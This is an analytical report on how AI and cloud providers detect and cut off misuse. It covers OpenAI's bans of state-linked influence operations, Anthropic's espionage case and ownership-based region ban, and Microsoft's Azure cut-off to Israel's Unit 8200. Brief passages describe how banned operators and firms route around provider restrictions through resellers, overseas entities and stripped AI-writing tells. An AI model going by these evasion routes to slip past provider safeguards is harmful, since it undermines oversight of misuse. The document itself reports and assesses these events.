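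In June 2026 OpenAI reported on two groups of accounts that likely originated in China. The first group posed as ordinary Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. Its operators were probably a social media team at a private technology company that worked for provincial governments. The second group produced cartoons and comments attacking US tariffs and technology policy. Its users wrote like people in China's public security system, but OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) does not establish exactly who employed them. Neither group seems to have attracted much genuine engagement.

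OpenAI had a stake in this case because it depends on new data centres and believed that accounts connected to the tariff campaign had spread false claims that ChatGPT had leaked users' data. In its report, OpenAI calls data centres a foundation of American technological leadership. A reader might easily conclude that opposition to them is a Chinese project, though OpenAI says the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had and seem not to have shifted public opinion.

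The fake think tank was the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel. OpenAI exposed it in August 2026, in the case described above involving Russian-language prompts and Telegram logos. The institute published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some credited to the wrong author. An article on migration was credited to an Australian professor of food science. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for posts promoting the articles, none of which it had written.

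Outsiders could check much of what OpenAI said about this campaign. The institute's website listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as affiliates. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and when submitting articles, but OpenAI could not say how they were connected to the operators in Russia. OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of Category 3.

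### Dark Clark and the false bylines, October 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two operations that had more success. The Russian one, Dark Clark, mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It also interfered in the politics of Argentina and Bolivia, among other countries.

Its operators appear to have controlled the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They ran it through an invented woman, Mia Clark. The centre's local staff produced much of its original research in good faith and seem not to have known that they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The operators discussed pay, hiring and firing in their ChatGPT accounts, which helped persuade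 OpenAI that they were running the centre and not just watching it (Johnson, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, 2026).

The incident behind the high rating began in Peru. The operators say that in May 2026 they posed as Lima's education authority and emailed schools telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that after a Polish news report about the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who profess support for Bandera from entering the country.

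OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category 5, the first operation at that level it had disrupted. It seems to have chosen that rating because of the politician's response, although other false stories also drew official denials. During protests in Bolivia, the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off La Paz's supply, and the government had to deny it. One could argue for Category 6, since at least one school apparently acted on a forged instruction. The rating is a judgement about a few striking events, and the campaign's total audience is unknown.

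ChatGPT played a small part in the campaign. The operators used it for some fake leaked documents and audio scripts, but in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models. According to Bot Mutiny, they mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. The ban therefore took little content away from the campaign, and the operators could still forge emails, pay the centre's researchers and write their own reports.

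The accounts led OpenAI to the front organisation and to a list of claimed successes that it could compare with press coverage. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut, as many people do at work, "but in this case it helped get them caught."

Internal reports are also unreliable evidence, because people write them to impress their bosses. OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and these false claims also make attribution harder. The operators claimed several stunts that others had already linked to Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's organisation. One was a made-up story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs. The operators also asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than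 about any other Russian organisation.

If Dark Clark belonged to Politology, it might be linked to the Russian state. Leaked documents published in February 2026 indicate that Russia's foreign intelligence service took over the network (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). But operators who exaggerate might also claim someone else's work, and OpenAI did not attribute the operation to Politology or to any agency.

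The Iranian operation relied more heavily on ChatGPT. Its operators used it to polish long articles, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors under seven invented names. They placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk. As a sideline, they also produced batches of social media comments. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2. It thought the operators were probably a firm working for hire, but it could not identify the firm or its client.

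Linvill considered AI more valuable to the Iranians than to the Russians. The Iranians used it to write English natural enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which he thought would have been much harder for an Iranian operation a few years earlier. Banning the Iranian operators took away a tool they needed, at least until they found another model that wrote English equally well.

### Espionage cases at Anthropic and Google

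Influence operations have to publish material, which providers can look for, but spies try to leave no public trace, so it is much harder for outsiders to check a company's account of banning them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group had used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

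Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. It also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Claude was carrying out much of the operation, so these bans directly interrupted the work, which the ban on Dark Clark's accounts mostly did not. The notifications may have mattered just as much, because an organisation that knows about an intrusion can look for the intruders even if they have switched to other tools.

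Google's threat intelligence group described an Iranian case that month in its *AI Threat Tracker* (2025). A state-sponsored hacking group asked Google's Gemini for help and pasted in material that revealed part of the group's own infrastructure. Google disabled the assets associated with the group's activity and said the disclosure had helped it disrupt the wider campaign. Like the Russians who drafted their internal reports in ChatGPT, the hackers had given an American company information they presumably wanted to hide.

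### Limits of the companies' evidence

These reports show fairly convincingly that people working on behalf of states use commercial AI models, and that providers can sometimes identify them. They are poor evidence of how common this is. The companies choose which cases to publish, and OpenAI called its findings about Chinese government users a limited snapshot. OpenAI may also find clumsy operators more often than careful ones. A rise in published cases could mean more abuse, better detection or a larger investigations team.

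The companies also do not publish a rate of missed or mistaken bans. OpenAI's reports do not include the number of suspicious accounts that turned out to be harmless, or the number of banned users who got their accounts back on appeal. This is a serious gap because OpenAI itself says that a meaningful share of the activity involves prompts that could be either innocent or abusive. A Chinese graduate student who uses a VPN, writes in Chinese and asks for political comments in English would share several features with the accounts in these reports.

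OpenAI's records also cover only what happened on its own service. For example, it could see Stop News prepare instructions for a video generator but could not tell which company's model produced the videos. Claims about the operations' effects are weaker still. When OpenAI's first report on influence operations showed little impact in 2024, Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University warned that "we should not over-index" on it, according to GZERO Media's *Generative influence*. Later results support that caution, as OpenAI has gone from reporting operations with almost no audience to reporting a Category 5 operation.

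OpenAI found that, across 30 influence operations, those that got content into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. This is plausible, and the Godsin articles are a good example. But the Breakout Scale ranks mainstream media above social media by definition, so any comparison based on its ratings would favour media placement regardless of audience size. The Iranian articles rated a 4, yet Johnson notes that they often drew few comments or reactions.

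Outside checks are most useful where an operation leaves public traces. Reporters could establish that a school in Peru held an event, and the experts named on the Burke Institute's website could say they had never heard of the institute. VIGINUM's work on Stop News made the operation look less successful than OpenAI had thought. Outsiders cannot check the prompts, which only the company holds and which contain most of the evidence about who was behind an account.

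### Returning operators and the gains from exposure

OpenAI rarely reports what happened to people after it banned them. Most of what it knows comes from operators who came back. OpenAI first reported on Stop News in October 2024, and the operation was using ChatGPT again within a year. Its operators now asked for far fewer images and more text, including scripts for an AI-generated presenter to read in short news videos. The change did not help much. In August 2025, its main Africa-focused account on X had 172 followers, and its most viewed video had 63,300 views.

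Iranian operators have also been persistent. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the company banned five accounts tied to two operations it had disrupted the year before. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that Michael Harrison, one of the seven false bylines exposed in October 2026, had already surfaced in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. The operators kept placing articles until October, so the exposure on Facebook evidently did not alert every editor they pitched.

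Other operators spread their work across several models. The No Bell user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Gemini and to alter a picture that Gemini seemed to have made. The Chinese "cyber special operations" ran Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. According to a July 2026 investigation that Lautman describes, Politology was paying for both ChatGPT and Claude. The investigation found subscription invoices tied to a Politology coordinator in the Central African Republic but did not connect those accounts to Dark Clark.

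These cases show that a ban can fail to stop an operator, but not how often this happens. If a banned operator gives up or moves to a model running on a private server, OpenAI has nothing further to find. The published cases therefore overrepresent people who returned to a service where OpenAI could see them.

There is better evidence that exposure helps other investigators. OpenAI says Anthropic's detailed reporting let it link the exposed operation to one of OpenAI's own earlier bans. Publication can also change how operators behave. VIGINUM found that Stop News's use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI published their reports, although the operators put more effort into text and video instead.

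Publishers can also act on a report, but do not always. NPR, citing NBC News, reported that Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, had run at least 21 articles by four of the invented Iranian authors. It has since taken down their author pages. One fake author's posts were still up on Daily Kos, an American site where anyone can post to the community section, when NPR published its story.

A provider that finds a covert operator has to decide when to ban the account. If it does so immediately, it stops helping the operation but may never find the operator's colleagues or learn what they do next. It may learn a great deal by waiting, but its model keeps doing their work in the meantime. The argument for waiting is fairly strong when the user mainly writes status reports, and much weaker when the model is helping to break into a company, as in the operation Anthropic found. OpenAI does not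 say how long it watched the accounts it reported, or whether it delayed any bans to learn more.

Operators can also learn from published reports what to avoid. Some have told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, the long dashes that many readers take for a sign of AI writing. One article from No Bell appeared on a Ghanaian website with the dashes missing and the sentences garbled. A more careful operator could conclude from the Dark Clark case that it should never send internal reports through an American company's servers. The Chinese unit that planned the campaign against Takaichi already had its own models, and OpenAI learned about it because one member still preferred ChatGPT for editing.

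## Excluding whole countries and their companies since 2024

A provider can block a region without the investigation it needs to ban a covert operator. OpenAI and Anthropic limited their services to listed countries before 2024, but people in unlisted countries often used them anyway. Both companies have since enforced these limits more strictly, and Anthropic now also excludes companies elsewhere that have owners in unlisted countries.

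### OpenAI's block of July 2024

In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers in China that it would soon block their access to its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to its models. China's government had long blocked ChatGPT, but developers could still reach OpenAI's models through the API and build their own tools on them, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. OpenAI's block took effect on 9 July.

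OpenAI was enforcing an existing rule. It served more than 160 countries at the time, but not mainland China or Hong Kong, as Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. Iran, North Korea and Russia were also unsupported, according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). The newsletter article *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* adds Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, and notes that OpenAI seems to have been serving API users in unsupported countries until then. The company gave no specific reason for the change, and a spokeswoman said only that it was "taking additional steps to block API traffic" from places it did not support, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported.

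OpenAI blocked requests based on where they came from, which a developer may not know. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes one developer who received a warning from OpenAI about traffic from unsupported regions and tried to stop that traffic. The developer used several API keys, the codes that identify a piece of software to OpenAI, and could not work out which keys carried the traffic.

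Two weeks before the block began, the Chinese suppliers Alibaba and Zhipu AI, a start-up backed by Tencent, posted notices encouraging OpenAI's Chinese users to switch to their models, BNN Bloomberg reported. Developers who lost access therefore had alternatives, although the new models might be weaker and developers would have to test their products again.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025, Anthropic barred organisations, including foreign subsidiaries, whose "ownership structures subject them to control from jurisdictions" where it does not offer its products. The rule covers any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those jurisdictions, but it can also apply when a smaller stake gives them control.

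Anthropic gave two reasons for the rule besides Chinese companies' legal duties to their government. It argued that subsidiaries could use Claude to build applications that end up serving hostile armed forces and intelligence agencies. It also warned that the companies could advance their own AI through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to give it some of the same abilities. This would help them compete with "trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries. Anthropic is one of those companies, so the rule also protects its business.

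An Anthropic executive put the revenue lost to the company's ban on Chinese-owned entities in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion at the time. The Decoder, also citing the Financial Times, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups that the ban could affect. A commentator quoted by TRT World called the ban the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company.

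Seven months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described a less sweeping approach. An interviewer asked how he could want AI to benefit all of humanity and also support limits on China. Amodei saw no contradiction, and said that a company could serve China through an API for drug research or energy production while restricting military and other high-risk uses, according to TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese history of Claude account bans. Anthropic later chose to judge customers by their ownership rather than their conduct.

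### How the ownership test works

Harbour Apps is an invented software company in Singapore. Its founders, who live there, hold 40% of its shares, and Straits Holdings, another Singapore company, holds 60%. Jiang Group, which has its headquarters in Hangzhou, China, owns 70% of Straits, and Singaporean investors own the rest. No Chinese company appears on Harbour's own list of shareholders.

Anthropic's announcement contains no formula for indirect ownership, and there are two obvious ways to calculate it. The first is to multiply the stakes. Jiang owns 70% of a company that owns 60% of Harbour, so its share is 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%, which is under the threshold. The second is to follow control. Jiang can outvote the other owners of Straits, and Straits can outvote Harbour's founders, so the whole 60% counts as Jiang's and Harbour loses access. The answers change as the stakes do:

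| Situation | Multiplying the stakes | Following control |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang owns 70% of Straits, which owns 60% of Harbour | 42%, allowed | 60%, barred |
| Jiang raises its stake in Straits to 90% | 54%, barred | 60%, barred |
| Jiang cuts its stake in Straits to 45% | 27%, allowed | No majority in Straits, allowed |
| Jiang keeps 70%, and a second Chinese company buys 20% of Harbour from the founders | 62%, barred | 80%, barred |

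The broader wording probably excludes Harbour in the first case, since Jiang could choose Harbour's directors through Straits. It might also exclude Harbour in the third case, where Jiang holds 45% of Straits. If hundreds of small investors held the other 55%, Jiang could still control Straits in practice, but Anthropic would have to know a good deal about those investors to be sure.

Some customers with closer ties to a state would pass the 50% test. If a Chinese citizen in Singapore personally owned all of Harbour, it would pass because no company in China would own any of it, although officials could still put pressure on the owner's relatives at home. A Singaporean firm with no Chinese shareholders would also pass, even if it wrote software for a Chinese ministry. Anthropic would have to find out about the work and rely on its other rules to stop it. Harbour's existing ownership would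 exclude it even if it only made a restaurant booking app and never dealt with an official.

### Workarounds and copying

Anthropic writes its list of supported regions into its contracts with businesses and individuals. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also let it suspend a user without notice, though they mention a way to appeal. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but that total covers every kind of violation and does not show how many users were in unsupported regions.

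Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, describes reports that the large Chinese companies Ant Group and ByteDance kept using Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* adds that Microsoft's Azure was one of those services. Anthropic responded by stepping up detection and closing accounts.

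Individuals turned to resellers, and TMTPost describes a market in ready-made accounts and in services that pass requests on to Claude. After Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026, sellers advertised accounts that had supposedly passed the check. Anthropic said it was looking for the networks that sell such access. At the same time, Claude gained a simplified Chinese interface, and its payment page offered the Chinese card network UnionPay and let users choose China as their billing region. Chinese users joked that Anthropic was luring them in to ban them, though Chinese speakers in supported countries might want some of these features.

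Anthropic estimates that customers it later judged to have violated its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which cites the filing for the company's planned stock market listing. TMTPost calculates that this amounts to $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion, based on revenue of about $33 billion. It assumes that Chinese users accounted for a considerable part of this, which is plausible, but Anthropic's estimate covers all violations, so comparing it with the "low hundreds of millions" of 2025 doesn't show how much the ownership rule costs the company.

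In mid-June 2026 Anthropic accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of distilling Claude on a massive scale, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). If the accusation is right, the ownership rule failed to keep out one of the best-known companies it probably covered. In October Anthropic published an article about its defences, which TMTPost summarises. Anthropic said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some of them less than two hours after the activity began, and that its detection system wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. Within four hours a Chinese blogger pointed out that the article also taught ordinary users how to avoid a ban.

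Anthropic objects to copying because of safety as well as lost sales. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns in its listing documents that competitors could reproduce Claude's abilities without its safety controls. The consumer terms already forbid anyone, in any country, from using Claude to train a competing model, but the ownership rule lets Anthropic close a Chinese subsidiary's account as soon as it identifies the owner, without waiting for evidence of copying.

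### The response in China

Chinese companies have responded more visibly than the Chinese government, which had never allowed ordinary access to ChatGPT. OpenAI's block hurt developers, while domestic suppliers stood to gain. Free Malaysia Today noted in 2025 that the absence of American products had spurred the growth of models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu.

Lo (2026) made a similar case to foreign readers in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, written after the US government's June order on Anthropic's newest models. Lo argues that cutting off non-Americans draws the rest of the world's attention to China's open models. A newspaper column about a government order is weak evidence of how customers reacted to Anthropic's own rule. But the incentive is the same in both cases, because a customer who has lost one American model has a reason to doubt the next.

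China could also retaliate. In a filing, Anthropic tells investors there is a risk that Beijing will limit access to American models or demand for them, Zhou reports.

### The rules in November 2026

Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026. People and businesses in unsupported areas cannot use Claude, and neither can companies elsewhere that are controlled by owners in those areas, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). The Russian state agency Sputnik reports in *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026) that any organisation registered or headquartered outside the supported countries loses access, as do all its staff, wherever they are. A company that moved its headquarters to Singapore but kept its registration in China would still lose access. The unsupported countries include China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria,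 Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen.

OpenAI's 2024 block went by the origin of the traffic, and the company still refused to serve Russia in 2026.

Anthropic's written criteria are location and ownership, so a Russian who lives in Berlin and works for a German company should be able to use Claude. By contrast, the US order of June 2026 covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026).

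Some users dispute this. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported that a Russian living in New Zealand on a four-year visa said in October 2026 that Anthropic had blocked his paid account as soon as he uploaded his passport. Russians in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems. One published a letter in which Anthropic's security team cited "a large number of signals" of usage policy violations but did not name any. Tech Times' *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason. The users may also have left out something relevant.

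EconoTimes reported that some Chinese passport holders kept their accounts after an identity check, while another passed a review on 31 October but lost access after a second on 12 November. A blanket ban on Chinese passports would not explain these different results. Anthropic may be considering passports together with other evidence, such as past connections from China, or applying its rules inconsistently. It had not published totals for identity checks or account closures by 12 November.

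### Ordinary firms and researchers

Most people in China, Russia or Iran do not work for their country's army or intelligence services. A region block shuts out a hospital laboratory in Shanghai along with a weapons institute, and critics can fairly object that the laboratory's staff are being penalized for the conduct of a government they did not choose.

Providers can reply that they have no good way to distinguish independent companies from state-linked ones. OpenAI's investigators often cannot tell who is paying a user, even when they can read the user's prompts. Checking a company's independence from the state would be harder, and passing the check would give little assurance, because a laboratory that is independent today may be ordered to hand over its data next year. Anthropic's argument about legal duties implies that the staff could not refuse, even if they wanted to.

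This reply is strong for a large company headquartered in China. It is weaker for Harbour Apps, whose data and managers are in Singapore, and it hardly applies to a Russian programmer in New Zealand with no employer in Russia. It also does not show that exclusion is the only remedy. Anthropic can read flagged prompts on its own service, so it could admit some known hospitals or universities for agreed purposes and watch for other uses, much as Amodei suggested in 2025. Distillation makes this difficult, because someone collecting answers to train a medical model may send the same questions as a doctor, and the provider would have to detect the copying from the pattern of requests. Anthropic says it can already do this with few errors, which makes a supervised exception look more feasible than its rule implies.

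The block also does the most harm to people who have few ways around it. ByteDance and Ant Group reportedly had foreign entities and cloud accounts they could use instead. A graduate student in Tehran who follows the rules has neither, and one who buys access from a reseller can lose the account and the work in it at any time.

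## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200, 2025

In 2025 reporters alleged that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit comparable to the US National Security Agency, was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft had to judge the unit by what it was doing rather than by its location or ownership. The unit belonged to the armed forces of a friendly state at war, and Microsoft had promised not to look at the unit's files.

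### The first reports and the first review

In January 2025, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* reported that dozens of Israeli army units had bought Azure services. In February, the Associated Press published its own investigation, based on internal company data. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level shortly before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. By July 2024, the military was storing more than 13.6 petabytes (13,600 terabytes) on Microsoft's servers.

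An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the army used Azure to transcribe and translate calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance, and could check the results against its own targeting systems. The army said such tools made its intelligence more accurate and had often helped it minimise civilian casualties. The army bought OpenAI's models through Azure, and OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, so any enforcement was likely to fall to Microsoft.

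Microsoft responded to the reports, and to its employees' concerns, on 15 May. After interviewing dozens of employees, assessing documents and hiring an outside firm, it said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza or that the defence ministry had broken its terms (Microsoft, 2025). It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. It added that militaries typically used their own or defence suppliers' software for surveillance.

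Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) noted in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* that Microsoft did not name the outside firm or release its report, and did not answer when they asked whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military during the review. The gaps in visibility that Microsoft had admitted do not explain what the review missed, because the phone calls were on the company's own cloud.

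### The stored phone calls

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a much more specific allegation. They had interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, and The Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won support for a separate, customised area within Azure. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit then worked on it together, in daily contact.

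Unit 8200's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, and Azure let it store the calls of millions of people. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. But an officer who had served in the West Bank said the army also searched the recordings for an excuse when it wanted to arrest someone but had no good reason.

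The documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025, but did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. After publication, the army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold cloud and AI services to the ministry.

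In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that human rights laws in France and Germany could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Microsoft instead enforced its own contract, with no court involved.

### A finding without the customer's files

On 15 August Microsoft announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would carry out a second review with help from technical consultants. The company said its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

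The reviewers examined only Microsoft's business records, which can show how much storage each subscription used, in which country, and which AI services the customer paid for. Emails and messages can show what employees understood about the work. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the unit was storing, but had heard that it was audio and that the unit's own servers were full. An email about such a conversation would be far better evidence of the storage's purpose than a bill.

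None of these records shows what a file contains. The reporters equated the 11,500 terabytes with about 200 million hours of audio, or roughly 58 megabytes an hour. Mobile networks compress calls much more than that, so the same space could hold many more hours of calls. It could also hold far fewer hours of video, or ordinary backups. Even a record that clearly described the files as intercepted calls might not show whether the callers were suspects or the general population, and it would not show whether anyone had used a particular call to choose a target.

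Microsoft's public finding, based on its business records, supported only "elements" of the reporting and did not confirm that the recordings had helped the army plan air strikes. The journalists' sources, some of whom had worked with the recordings, provided some of the information missing from those records.

According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry's representatives an opportunity to show that their use of the disabled services complied with its terms. This is a sensible way to handle evidence that only the customer can see, but it works less well with intelligence agencies, which may refuse to explain themselves even when they have done nothing wrong. Microsoft does not say in the summary whether the ministry supplied anything, or whether it had this opportunity before the company disabled the services.

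Microsoft reasonably relied on this evidence to end a service under a contract. It did not try to accuse particular officers of particular abuses, for which the evidence would have been weak.

### The services that stopped and continued

Microsoft told Israeli officials late in the week before its announcement that Unit 8200 had broken the company's terms by storing the surveillance data on Azure, according to people familiar with the situation cited in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of The Guardian's report. Smith announced the cut-off to employees on 25 September but did not name the unit or list the storage and AI subscriptions Microsoft had disabled. Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press whether Unit 8200 was involved, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud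 and AI Products*.

Microsoft continued its other business with the ministry. In its later summary, the company says it still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and Azure AI services, including translation. Human Rights Watch (2025) called the decision "an important first step" and urged Microsoft to review all its business with the Israeli authorities.

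A provider that imposes a narrow cut-off must decide which products are too closely tied to the prohibited use. Berger (2025) asks in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* whether a company that objects to the surveillance programme should also worry about intelligence staff using Word, Excel or Windows. Microsoft seems to have limited its cut-off to services that stored and processed the surveillance data, and it left office software available.

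### The effect on Unit 8200

Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft acted. It appears to have transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes of calls out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the investigation's publication and about six weeks before Microsoft notified the ministry. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded when The Guardian asked about this.

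An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the cut-off did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. According to Berger, other military officials told Israeli news outlets that the unit had backed up the data before it lost access. All Israel News cites a military radio journalist who said the unit had prepared and was continuing its operations. The military had good reasons to play down any harm, and these accounts seem to rest largely on its word. Still, the early transfer makes them believable about the recordings.

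Replacing the tools that searched and transcribed the recordings may have been harder. According to Ynetnews' *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott*, there was no easy alternative, and moving the data, adapting to a new platform and training staff could take months. Even if the unit kept every call, it may have worked more slowly for a time.

The surveillance might not have had to leave Azure. The Associated Press asked Microsoft how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not answer. Microsoft's billing records might show a sudden rise in storage elsewhere in the defense ministry, but the company would again have to find out what the new files were without opening them.

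Shwartz Altshuler considers the loss much more serious. In *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an Israel Democracy Institute opinion article, she argues that Israel has put its intelligence systems at the mercy of foreign companies' compliance staff. She fears the same could happen to battlefield command systems, airport facial recognition and the app that warns civilians of attacks. Local data centres would not help if a company abroad could still switch off the software running in them.

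Her article contains little evidence that Unit 8200 suffered lasting damage, but her argument is mainly about the next cut-off. Unit 8200 had weeks of public warning and could take its data to another supplier, which Ukraine's troops could not do when Starlink failed near Kherson. She is less convincing on Project Nimbus, where she assumes that Google and Amazon could cut Israel off for misuse, although the leaked terms reportedly forbid them from doing so.

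### Employees and journalists

Microsoft staff had been protesting for months. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, wanted the company to end all its work for the Israeli military. An engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at a company conference in May 2025, and protesters later occupied Smith's office, according to Calcalist's *Microsoft cuts off Israel’s Unit 8200 from cloud services after surveillance revelations*. By late September, more than a dozen employees had been fired or arrested after protests. In July, 60 investors with $80 million in shares also asked the company to review how it monitored customers who misuse AI, but their stake was too small to give them much voting power.

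The protests helped bring about the first review, but that review cleared the company. Microsoft changed its position only after journalists published a specific claim that it could check against its own records. Microsoft employees were among the journalists' sources, and the employee protests probably also made the claim harder to ignore, though nobody can say whether Microsoft would have acted on the reporting alone.

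Hossam Nasr, a protest organiser whom Microsoft had fired, told the Associated Press that the cut-off was a "significant and unprecedented win" but covered only a small subset of services to one unit. *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, a Ynetnews article, describes a planned and well-funded campaign to make technology companies sever their ties with Israel, and argues that The Guardian's investigation pushed Microsoft into a corner. That account of the pressure may be fair, but it does not undermine the finding, which rests on Microsoft's own records as well as on what the campaigners and reporters alleged.

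### Staff and rule changes in 2026

In spring 2026 Microsoft sent investigators to its Israeli sales office. According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, they summoned the office's head, Alon Haimovich, over a claim that local management had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft announced in May that he would leave at the end of the month. Several managers in the office's governance department also left. Globes reported that Microsoft France would run the office temporarily, but company sources denied this to Ynetnews.

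Arab News' *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over spy probe* cites a Guardian report that the investigation found a lack of openness towards the parent company among staff in Israel. This would help explain why the first review, which relied on interviews with employees, failed. It also directs blame away from head office, although senior Microsoft executives attended the 2021 meeting with Sariel and leaked documents record Nadella calling the partnership "critical". Microsoft denies that its leaders supported or were involved in the surveillance project.

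Both Israeli outlets think Microsoft had a legal motive as well as an ethical one. It kept some of the ministry's data in Europe, where it could face lawsuits and fines over the surveillance. Globes reported that Microsoft's head office was also examining other military units' use of its services.

Microsoft published its final summary in June 2026. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. The company said it was tightening its review of national security work before it signs contracts, and would periodically reconsider how its policies apply as a project or a conflict changes. It promised more guidance for employees and a closer look at how it manages staff with foreign security clearances, who may be legally barred from telling head office about a customer's secret work. Microsoft had already added a channel in 2025 for staff to report suspected misuse anonymously.

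The Decoder criticised the summary because nobody had examined the contents of the military's data and because Microsoft did not mention the departures in Israel. The new measures do not let Microsoft look inside customers' files either, so it will still rely partly on tips. Some employees remain dissatisfied. In July 2026 a Microsoft technician in Italy resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and called on colleagues to act, according to ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026).

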